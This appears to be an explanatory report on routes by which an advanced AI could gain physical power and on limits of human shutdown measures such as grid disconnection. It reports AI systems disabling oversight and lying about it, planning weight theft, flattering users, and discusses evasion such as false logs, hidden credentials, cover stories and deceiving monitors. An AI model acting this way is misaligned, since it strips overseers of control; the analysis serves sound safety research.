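# How an advanced AI could gain physical power: the known routes, their limits, and why no list of them is complete

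## What physical leverage means for an AI without a body

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that takes in data and puts out text, code or commands. It cannot lift a box or turn a valve by itself, but it can have physical effects through things and people that respond to signals. A motor turns when a controller sends it current, a bank moves money on a valid instruction, and a courier drives to the address given in a message. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it, have argued for years about whether an advanced AI could gain control over machines, laboratories or power stations.

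A dam operator sitting at a desk can release the water, hold it back, or make demands of everyone downstream. That operator has physical leverage, the ability to cause, prevent or threaten large physical effects. Lawmakers already assume that software can have such effects. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which covers the largest AI developers, defines an AI model partly by outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments".

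*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) answers the objection that AI has no body by describing a robot as one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. It adds that even a model with no tools has effects if people act on what it writes. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites crime bosses who ran their empires from prison and a language model whose output brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. The gathering was a physical effect but hardly leverage, because it was small and nothing suggests that the model could have produced it on purpose.

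### Handles, routes and the parts of an AI

Someone who cannot leave bed can still get a roof repaired if they have a phone, a bank account and a roofer who turns up. Each of these is a handle, a point where a decision becomes an effect. A handle can be a switch, an account, a machine or a person who follows instructions. A route is a chain of steps, such as the one from the first phone call to the mended roof. For an AI, it leads from its starting position to physical leverage. Much of the literature uses the term "pathway" instead.

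"Handle" here means what researchers call affordances, permissions or levers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes the first two. Affordances are the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world, and permissions are the authorisations to use them. For example, a company payment card is an affordance and its spending limit is a permission, so raising the limit gives the cardholder more power without a new card.

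The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, makes nearly the same distinction between "access" and "permissions". It adds criticality, the importance of whatever the AI system acts on. Criticality distinguishes an account that orders office paper from one that schedules a power grid, even though the two may look much alike in software.

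An agent is an AI model set up to take actions through tools over many steps. A chatbot might suggest a train, while an agent can buy the ticket, detect a cancellation and book the next train. According to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the important difference between agents and earlier generative models is that agents can act, directly affecting their surroundings and the systems they connect to.

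A trained model consists of weights, a file of numbers. Anyone who holds the file can make a copy as good as the original, but running the model requires compute, the chips and electricity on which AI models train and run. "Without a body" is therefore a loose description, because an AI always depends on physical equipment, which at the start belongs to somebody else.

Intelligence does not supply handles by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki write an AI system's effective power as

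$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{effective}} = F(\mathbf{c}, a, r, d, k; \eta)$$

where **c** stands for cognitive capabilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for access to resources, *d* for delegated authority, *k* for coordination and coupling with other systems, and η for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. They give *F* no particular form, so nobody can compute anything with it. It does make clear that cognitive ability is one input among several. A brilliant model whose output nobody reads has almost no effective power, while a mediocre one that dispatches ambulances has a good deal.

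### Damage, catastrophe, takeover, extinction

Public debate about AI "doom" conflates several different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people use the word to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The same article lists estimates of the probability of doom from 10% to 99.99%. Some of that spread may come from people defining doom differently.

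Local damage is harm that stays within one place or organisation and that people can repair. An AI can cause it without gaining any power. Suppose an agent manages the heating in a block of flats and shuts down the boilers during a hard frost. The pipes burst, the residents call a plumber, and the landlord removes the agent.

A catastrophe is harm on a much larger scale, and the threshold is a matter of convention. California sets its legal threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The damage must arise from a single incident, according to a state Assembly analysis of the bill. This threshold is low by the standards of the risk literature, since the crash of one full airliner would exceed it in size.

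Takeover means that an AI system, or a group of them, gains power that humans can no longer take back. Extinction means that no humans remain alive. Sienicki and Sienicki apply this definition strictly, so a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if some people survived. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use the slightly wider term "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans.

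Damage and catastrophe describe how much harm is done, takeover describes who holds power, and extinction describes whether anyone is left. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the direction of civilisation while people remain numerous and prosperous. Extinction without takeover is also possible. Critch and Tsimerman classify omnicides by who intends the killing, and in several of their categories that is a state, an institution or an individual. In those cases AI helps humans do the killing, and no AI has to hold power.

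A scale based only on harm can therefore miss a takeover in which few people die. Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity and persistence. "Deviation" is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is difficult and costly to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as extinction would be. They leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so such a takeover has no obvious place on their chart.

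*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a rough guess of about a 25% chance of literal extinction if misaligned AIs (systems whose behaviour goes badly against their developers' intentions) take over. It estimates that around 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases, which brings expected deaths to about half of everyone alive.

In the worst case, AIs that held all power and had no reason to keep humans alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would probably slow that expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough for the AIs to spare people. AIs could conceivably take over without causing extinction, controlling every important source of power on Earth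 while leaving people alive in some protected area.

The notes are presented as low-effort and speculative, and their weak point is the estimate of perhaps an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to spare humans. One reader replied that the chance was 10 to 15% at most. If the reader is right, most takeovers would kill everyone. Neither number is based on measurement, which is a good reason to assess takeover and extinction separately. Researchers at the policy institute RAND have studied extinction as a separate question.

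### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses "loss of control" for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would require extreme sacrifice or be impossible. This can happen in two ways.

In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human oversight, for example by disabling monitoring, concealing what they have done or resisting shutdown. The report describes small laboratory versions in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it when confronted. According to the report, the severe form requires an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it access and opportunity. The report's assessment in February 2026 was that existing systems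 showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. By July, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *Singapore Consensus* that control-undermining capabilities and behaviours had become a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

Passive loss of control happens when people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that human control gradually weakens, without any resistance from the AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises how competitive pressure and strong trust in AI lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. A hospital that lets software plan its staffing for ten years, until no employee can draw up a rota, has lost a small amount of control in this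 way.

Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people would lose control if an AI failure wrecked the food supply, even if no machine ended up in charge of the food. Loss of control is therefore a broader category than takeover. What counts as takeover is also open to dispute. The Redwood notes count only power AIs seize, and exclude power they acquire through trades with humans and deals they largely honour. This report uses a broader definition, which depends on whether humans can take the power back, however the AIs acquired it.

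### Why an AI might seek power

The usual argument is that resources help with most goals. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) gave this argument, known as instrumental convergence, its modern form. A robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so staying on helps with that errand and nearly any other. Money, information and compute are similarly useful. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), accordingly define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that capable agents with faulty objectives could have reason to gain and keep power, and that humans could end up permanently disempowered.

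Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the idea formally. The model agent has randomly drawn final goals and always picks the option with the highest expected value according to those goals. Power is useful to most such agents, but Tarsney also proves that no suitable measure of power can rank every pair of options. Whether an agent gains more from a workshop or a library, for example, depends on its goals, so an observer who does not know them can predict little. Prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because that serves almost any goal.

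The main objection, from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that the fact that something would help an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone that it will do so when the result would be catastrophic for others. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that care so little about the consequences that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to get what they want. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show that such agents are likely. Those arguments may still be right about some systems.

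Experiments have not settled the question. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of frontier models, found power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks on average, before correcting for bias. The test readily detected power-seeking when researchers prompted a model to seek power, so the low figure is not simply due to a failure to detect it. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

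From here on, this report covers what an AI could do, not how likely it is to want to. The two questions are separate because a route involves the same physical steps whether the AI is pursuing its own goal, making an error, or obeying a person who wants the result.

### Seven routes

Published work discusses seven main routes by which an AI could gain physical power. Each depends on who controls the means of acting on the physical world, how long the effects take and whether anyone can undo them.

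- An AI could work through the tools and permissions that its operators give it, and get human helpers to do what it cannot.
- It could acquire more compute, and so run faster, in more copies or on machines that its developers do not control.
- By breaking into computer systems, it could reach handles that nobody meant to give it, including some that run physical equipment.
- Robots, factories and weapons would let it move, build or destroy things directly.
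- Bioengineering could produce organisms that spread and do harm without further instructions from anyone.
- With money, or control of the financial systems that move it, an AI could buy goods and labour from people who may not know who is paying.
- Companies, governments and armies could come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer afford to switch it off.

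## Who controls the switches, accounts and machines

Most switches, accounts and machines are controlled by several parties with different powers. In a hotel, for example, a guest with a key card can open the door of a room. The front desk can cancel the card, which keeps the guest from coming back in but won't remove a guest who has already bolted the door from the inside. That takes a manager with tools, or the police.

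Handle control consists of three powers. A party can operate a handle if it can make the handle produce its effect. It can block a handle if it can stop someone else from operating it, either beforehand or partway through. It can take a handle back if it can regain use of it from someone else and shut them out. A company that gives an AI agent permission to spend money lets the agent operate an account but normally keeps the power to block it. Takeover depends on the power to take handles back, so an AI that operated ten thousand machines would not have taken over if people could reliably recover all of them.

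The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives an example of that last power in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, May 2023). In 2015, hackers with suspected ties to Russia got into computers that controlled part of Ukraine's power grid, and about 200,000 people lost electricity. The utility's workers restored power within a few hours by bypassing the computers, which they could do because the grid could still run without them.

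An AI can also affect what happens to a switch, account or machine over which it has none of these powers. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, large numbers of users demanded that it continue, according to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*. The model had no access to the switch and was not trying to recruit anyone. It had just flattered people. OpenAI kept all its powers over the model, but using them now meant angering customers. Unlike possession, this kind of influence depends on someone else's decision and ends if that person changes their mind. Still, if an AI convinces the only person at the emergency stop that nothing is wrong, the machine keeps running just as it would if the AI had disabled the button.

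### The case for keeping hold of the physical world

Lee's essay is an answer to people, such as Nick Bostrom, who expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to be able to take over the world if it wants to. Lee finds it entirely plausible that AI will match or surpass human thinking and speed up its own development. The dispute is about what happens after that. The argument has five premises:

1. Controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, which intelligence does not supply by itself.
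2. A rogue AI would start without control of any of them.
3. To get them it would need people willing to help in secret for months or years, and an AI would struggle to inspire that kind of loyalty.
4. It would also need people to keep its data centres and networks running, because robots cannot do that work.
5. Robots will become capable of it only gradually, so an AI takeover would take decades and leave time to change course.

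Lee concludes that people should focus on keeping control of physical assets, a position Lee calls "physicalism". That means keeping safety-critical computers on separate networks with human workers on site, considering manual overrides for self-driving cars, and keeping human operators in charge of military hardware.

The claim that physical power takes more than intelligence has the best support. Lee's main example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and spent billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use the bombs. But the example also supports the other side, because a letter led to all of that, and someone who only wanted the bomb to exist would have been satisfied. The claim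 is weakest when an AI's goal can be met no matter who owns the means of achieving it.

A rogue AI may already control physical systems, depending on where it is deployed. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. The most convincing part of *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is its suggestion that AI companies might simply put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots and be proud of their boldness. The AI would not need to trick anyone. However, such a company would give the AI only the power to operate the robots. A warehouse owner who lets an AI drive the forklifts can still switch them off, at least until the warehouse cannot manage without the AI.

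Lee doubts that an AI could recruit helpers, because people trust old friends more than strangers and are more easily persuaded in person than by email. The supplement answers that an AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or just ask. Lee's premise is weak because it assumes that helpers must be loyal, and a contractor who believes the job is ordinary has no secret to keep. The supplement's examples have limits too. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o were asking a company to keep a product, which is very different from building something in secret for a year. And the crime bosses who ran empires from prison already had an organisation, whereas a newly escaped AI would have to build one.

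An AI would depend on human technicians. Lee points out that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, along with any AI connected to it. That gives an AI a good reason not to kill everyone early on, but it is a much weaker reason to think an AI won't take over, because an AI in power could keep the technicians at work by paying or threatening them.

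The prediction of a slow, multi-decade process has the weakest support. It rests mainly on how few dexterous robots existed in 2023, but the supplement notes that the longer AIs take to become smart, the more robots there will be. Extra time also helps only if people use it. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* complains that when AI companies observed their models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as the AI being too incompetent to succeed. Some of those reasons may have been correct, but a company that dismisses every incident gains nothing from a slow takeover.

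Lee also argues from the record of attacks on physical facilities. A cybersecurity expert named the Ukrainian blackout and two other cases as the most significant in 15 years. Lee thinks that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance and not a threat to human existence. There would then be about 20 major attacks a year, and one ten times as large as the Ukrainian attack would leave two million people without power. "Nuisance" seems too mild, but Lee is right that this is far from takeover, provided that workers can still restore the power.

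### Cutting the power to a data centre

Electricity is a good test of Lee's advice, because every AI needs it and people control the supply. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that if an AI escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power fast enough.

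Cutting the power makes most sense in a middle range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that people can identify. In a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles to doing so. An agent that could set itself up elsewhere before people could detect it and issue an order would probably survive a power cut.

In one illustrative scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where customers rent space for their machines. The original model's developer has no operational control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates credentials that nobody has a complete list of. It starts extracting payments labelled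 as consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice any of this because the agent gives it false logs.

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Response | Who has to act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
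| Disconnect the AI from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to cut the facility off | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must cooperate, a single missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
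| Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Officials would reach the bottom of the table if the developer was unwilling or unable to act, if the AI had turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or if people could not agree quickly enough that the AI was out of control. Colgan and colleagues argue that this combination is less improbable than it may sound, because a hostile AI would try to bring it about by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

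A power cut would be decisive only against an AI that is good enough at deception to defeat every earlier response but unable to move quickly to other machines. Such a system could exist, since moving takes a copy of the weights and suitable hardware, and deceiving people takes neither. Still, the range of such cases may be narrow.

Colgan and colleagues identify five problems that could undermine an order to cut the power to an AI, including the difficulty of locating the AI, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating the AI is difficult partly because running a model takes far less compute than training one, so the sites that could host it are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

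#### The law

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American electricity law does not provide for the sudden, urgent disconnection of an industrial site, or for a computing facility that could endanger people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but a rogue AI could copy itself in the meantime.

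The nearest federal power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes it as authority designed for wartime conditions and sudden emergencies. The Energy Department has generally used it to let power stations run at maximum output in extreme weather (Hoplamazian, 2026, *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*). Since January 2026 the department has also used it to let grid operators direct data centres to switch to their own backup generators. One such order applied for three days in May to PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator (Department of Energy, 2026, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*). As of July PJM had never used this authority. If it had, the data centres would have kept computing on backup power.

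The delay comes from PJM's limited authority, not from the equipment. During record demand in early July, Hoplamazian reports, PJM warned data centres to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes, but it has no general right to make them do so. When it proposed a plan to change this during shortages, it said that it had no authority to curtail power to data centres and would need others to cooperate, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. In October federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centres more responsibility in shortages, according to Kyrylenko's article *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (2026) in the conservative magazine The New American.

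Texas does require customers that draw more than 75 megawatts to cut their power use, but only in grid emergencies, according to the Compute Law Blog. An AI's escape would not create such an emergency if the grid had plenty of electricity to spare, so the rule would not apply.

It is unclear whether the federal government could call the AI itself an emergency, and a recent dispute over a Michigan coal plant offers evidence on both sides. The Energy Department had used emergency orders to stop the plant from retiring. In September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out one of these orders and criticised the department's broad reading of "emergency" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). In November the department issued another order for the plant anyway. The owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton,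 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*).

So a government may act on doubtful authority and a company may comply, which weakens the legal objection somewhat. But disconnecting a paying customer exposes a utility to a different risk than keeping a plant running, and its lawyers might well want a court order before cutting off service.

#### The generators

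Even a prompt and lawful disconnection from the grid might not stop the computers, because data centres can switch to backup power. On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure shut down a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. In response, data centres using about 3,800 megawatts left the grid without warning and switched to backup power, according to the grid operator PJM. It was the largest event of its kind on PJM's grid. Two earlier events, in 2024 and 2025, involved about 1,500 megawatts each.

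In the 2024 event, the data centres' own protection equipment, not the utility's, disconnected them from the grid, as the American Public Power Association explains. Most of the disconnected load stayed off the grid for hours. Power Magazine attributes this to a scheme inside the data centres that counts voltage disturbances and typically switches to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand.

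These data centres had, in effect, been through a grid disconnection, and their backup systems took over as intended. A long enough cut would still shut them down once their generators ran out of fuel, but an agent might need only a few hours to copy itself elsewhere. The events also weaken the objection that suddenly disconnecting a data centre could destabilise the grid. Voltage and frequency swung widely in July, but PJM brought supply and demand back within its required limits in nine minutes, after losing far more load than a single data centre normally draws.

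Some data centres have their own power plants. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department called one such data centre, powered by a gas plant, critical to national security. Cutting its grid connection might make little difference, and part of the government would have a strong reason to oppose a shutdown.

For these reasons, Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection a weak backstop at best. They see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms do not act voluntarily. The utility can physically cut the supply but has no clear authority to do so against a rogue AI. A court can grant that authority, but perhaps too late for the switch to be of much use, and the data centre operator can keep the machines running without the utility or the court. The Ukrainian workers were better placed because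 they were restoring their own employer's grid and had no reason to wait for a judge.

#### Who would give the order

Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out the decision. For example, a "kill switch" bill from July 2026 would have AI companies disable or throttle a rogue model's technical processes and involves no physical switch, according to the German broadcaster DW. That could work when the company controls the machines, which it does not in the colocation example. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also finds no clear thresholds for deciding when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

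Developers are trying to remove the delay by automating the response. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI system monitoring other AIs. This could be much faster than a court, at least on machines that OpenAI controls. But blocking an AI would then depend on software that another AI might learn to deceive.

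## When a route can still be stopped

Being able to shut down an AI helps only if someone does it soon enough. If a pipe bursts overnight, a caretaker who closes the valve at midnight saves the carpets, but closing it at six in the morning may save only the walls.

Latency is the time between a decision and its effect, or between an event and the response to it. On a route to physical leverage, the time to act runs from the AI's first step to an effect that people cannot undo. The time to be noticed runs from the same first step until someone who can respond realises that something is wrong. The time to respond runs from that moment until the response works, including any hours people spend arguing or looking for whoever has the password. People can stop the route if

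$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{respond}} < T_{\text{act}}$$

The security writer Winn Schwartau proposed much the same rule for computer networks, calling it time-based security. A system is secure if its protection lasts longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. Schwartau gives the example of a jeweller's shop whose window offers no protection because one hammer blow breaks it. The alarm goes off within a second and the robbers assume the police need two minutes to arrive, so the shop is exposed for 121 seconds. For an office network, Schwartau allows ten seconds to detect an intruder, two minutes to alert somebody, five for that person to reach a keyboard and two to fix the problem, just over nine minutes in all. In some companies the alert alone can take 64 hours, from five on Friday afternoon to nine on Monday morning.

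A jeweller who loses what thieves can grab in two minutes can claim on the insurance and reopen. The condition above is about losses that nobody can make good, so the response has to arrive before the loss becomes irreversible, however much damage has built up by then.

### Ten minutes and a hundred weeks

Suppose an AI agent starts copying a large file to a machine outside the company that runs the agent, and the file is useless until the last part arrives. Suppose also that another AI directs contractors to build an unauthorised factory, which people could no longer take back once it was running. All the numbers in this table are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

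| Case | Time to be noticed | Time to respond | Total | Time to act | Stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File, first alarm works | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes |
| File, first alarm fails | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 65 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| Factory, first inspection works | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 30 weeks | 100 weeks | Yes |
| Factory, first inspection fails | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 40 weeks | 100 weeks | Yes |

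If a single alarm is missed, the file is lost, because the next check comes 50 minutes after the copying has finished. With an inspection every ten weeks, inspectors could miss the factory six times in a row, discover it in week 70 and still close it in time, in week 90. Discovering it in week 80 would be too late. Engineers who protect physical sites call the last alarm that still leaves enough time to respond the critical detection point, which for the factory is the inspection in week 70.

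Slow building helps inspectors less if their inspections all fail for the same reason. If each inspection independently has an even chance of catching the factory, the chance that all seven useful inspections miss it is below 1%. But if every inspector relies on the same forged permit, either all of them catch the factory or none do, and the chance of missing it stays at one half. An AI might therefore gain more from a good cover story than from building faster.

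Noticing a problem can be the slowest step in stopping it, even when nobody has forged anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's own alert came eight days after its agents first ran commands on another company's servers. OpenAI reported that the models involved were shut down four days after the alert.

People can act fastest when the response does little harm and is easy to reverse, because they don't need to be sure there is a threat. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for an hour on slight evidence, and stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices plunge. Cutting the power to a data centre does much more harm and might have to wait for a court.

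People may also take as long to respond as they do now while everything else speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which the technology and events of the past century happen in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

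If technology sped up tenfold and people did not, everyone would in effect be awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In the invented example, the factory would take ten weeks to build and would be running by the first inspection.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Irreversibility is a matter of degree, although the condition treats it as all or nothing. It depends on how far people can undo an effect in time and without unbearable sacrifice. A glazier can replace a broken window by the afternoon, but an oak planted to replace an old one will not give the same shade this century.

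Stix and colleagues grade loss of control from deviation through bounded to strict. They define severity as how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence as how hard it is to keep the AI from doing more harm and to interrupt any harmful process it has already started. They compare interrupting such a process to stopping a row of dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence is different from irreversibility, because a fire can be easy to put out and still have burnt the only copy of a manuscript.

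To chart the grades, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. Their scale is logarithmic and reaches 100 points at $550 trillion, so doubling an event's cost adds only about two points. The deviation grade covers events that cost up to about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so all of them are above that grade.

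Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, because the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Every scenario therefore lies on the chart's diagonal, so the chart cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but permanent. They consider the two measures close enough for these 12 scenarios and invite others to find better ones. Mild but permanent events deserve more attention than the chart allows, because they may not alarm anyone enough to respond.

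A power cut is almost fully reversible. Once power returns, the grid works as it did before, but a patient whose ventilator stopped at home may have died in the meantime. Stix and colleagues cite evidence that the economic cost of a blackout rises with its length, so a three-month cut would do much more damage than a three-hour one, even if both began the same way.

People can delete a copied weights file in seconds, but only if they know where it is, and finding one copy does not show that there are no others. The copying may therefore be irreversible in practice. But the file does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable hardware, so people who fail to stop the copying may still be able to keep control by preventing the file from being run.

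Switching off an AI would not stop an organism it had already released, because the organism reproduces without instructions. Stopping the organism could be very hard even though stopping the AI might be easy, and it may become impossible long before the worst of the harm occurs. Settlers released European rabbits in Australia in the nineteenth century, and fences, poison and introduced diseases have reduced their numbers without eliminating them. Vaccination did eradicate smallpox, but the final worldwide campaign took about a decade, and the disease had already killed hundreds of millions of people.

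A delegated legal power can be fully reversible in law but hard to take back in practice. A city council that lets an AI system approve building permits can withdraw the power with one vote. But the vote won't remove the buildings already built, and it gets harder every year as planning staff retire and developers sign contracts that assume quick approval. Even if the council had ten years to act and needed only a month, it could still fail, because it would lose the option gradually, with no single event to warn it. The risk is greater if the AI also administers the procedure for taking the power back.

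### Fast minds and slow hands

Routes that need factories or laboratories look slow, and much of the disagreement about AI takeover is over whether they would stay slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first theorists of AI risk, argued in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that they need not stay slow.

Yudkowsky's chapter answers the objection that even a fast mind can affect the world only as quickly as the hands it directs. Signals travel along human nerves at about half a millionth of the speed of light, so physics allows a brain to think a million times faster than a human one, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds. The chapter asks the reader to picture a human civilisation locked in a box, able to move things outside only with mechanical arms that travel microns per second. Its people would put all their creativity into getting faster arms.

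Much faster machinery is physically possible. Molecules interact in far less than a billionth of a second, and the engineer Eric Drexler analysed molecular machinery that could complete more than a million operations a second. Yudkowsky says the fast mind would seek "rapid infrastructure", a means of changing the physical world quickly and on a large scale. The chapter sketches one way of getting it in about a week, which Yudkowsky presents as pure imagination, adding that a smarter mind might find a better one. Once the AI had this infrastructure, events would happen at the AI's speed, so people can realistically intervene in such a route only during the slow part before then.

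The physics is sound, but it doesn't settle the hardest step, which is getting the design right. Fast machinery may be possible even if nobody can design it correctly mainly by thinking, and thinking can't supply measurements that nobody has made.

Another example in the same chapter partly supports the other side. The power of the first nuclear reactor doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for its operators to control, because a small fraction of the neutrons, less than 1%, came out about ten seconds late. Without them, a reaction growing by the same proportion in each generation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to warn that a process can run far faster than the research that produced it. But those few late neutrons also slowed the reaction by a factor of 1,200, and a few slow steps could similarly slow an AI's route to physical power.

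#### The case for trial and error

*Contra EY*, a 2022 essay whose title uses Yudkowsky's initials, argues that every really new technology has slow steps of this kind. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but both companies were building on decades of earlier work. By the essay's count, the Wright brothers needed four years to build a successful aeroplane, and the first mass-produced one came 23 years later. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years from first synthesis to mass production.

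An AI, however clever, would need people to run its experiments until it had built something better to run them. The essay predicts that replacing human supply chains with robots would take it at least 30 years.

Seizing existing factories would not remove the delay, as a reader quoted in the essay explains. Even a highly automated factory makes a particular set of products and needs physical changes to make anything else. It also relies on people to bring in materials and to test or assemble the finished goods. A computer chip spends 14 to 24 weeks on the production line, even when the specialised machinery is already in place. An AI might well cut that time by redesigning the line, but someone would first have to build and install the new machines.

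The factory argument is more convincing than the history. The historical intervals include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem, and their length depends on the starting date one chooses. *Contra EY* counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but the bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938.

The 30-year figure is an estimate for independence, so it also applies only to an AI that wants to survive without people. The essay accepts that an AI with no interest in its own survival could do enormous harm much sooner, using means that humans already have.

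#### Fewer trials, or more at once

An AI could shorten trial and error by testing designs in simulation first, or by running many trials at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new device needs 100 trials of two weeks each. One laboratory running them one at a time would take 200 weeks. If simulation eliminated 80 of the trials and ten laboratories shared the other 20, the work would take four weeks. But if each trial depended on the result of the one before, extra laboratories would not help, and the 20 trials would take 40 weeks. Ten laboratories would also place more orders and employ more people who might ask questions, so an AI might have to choose between speed and secrecy.

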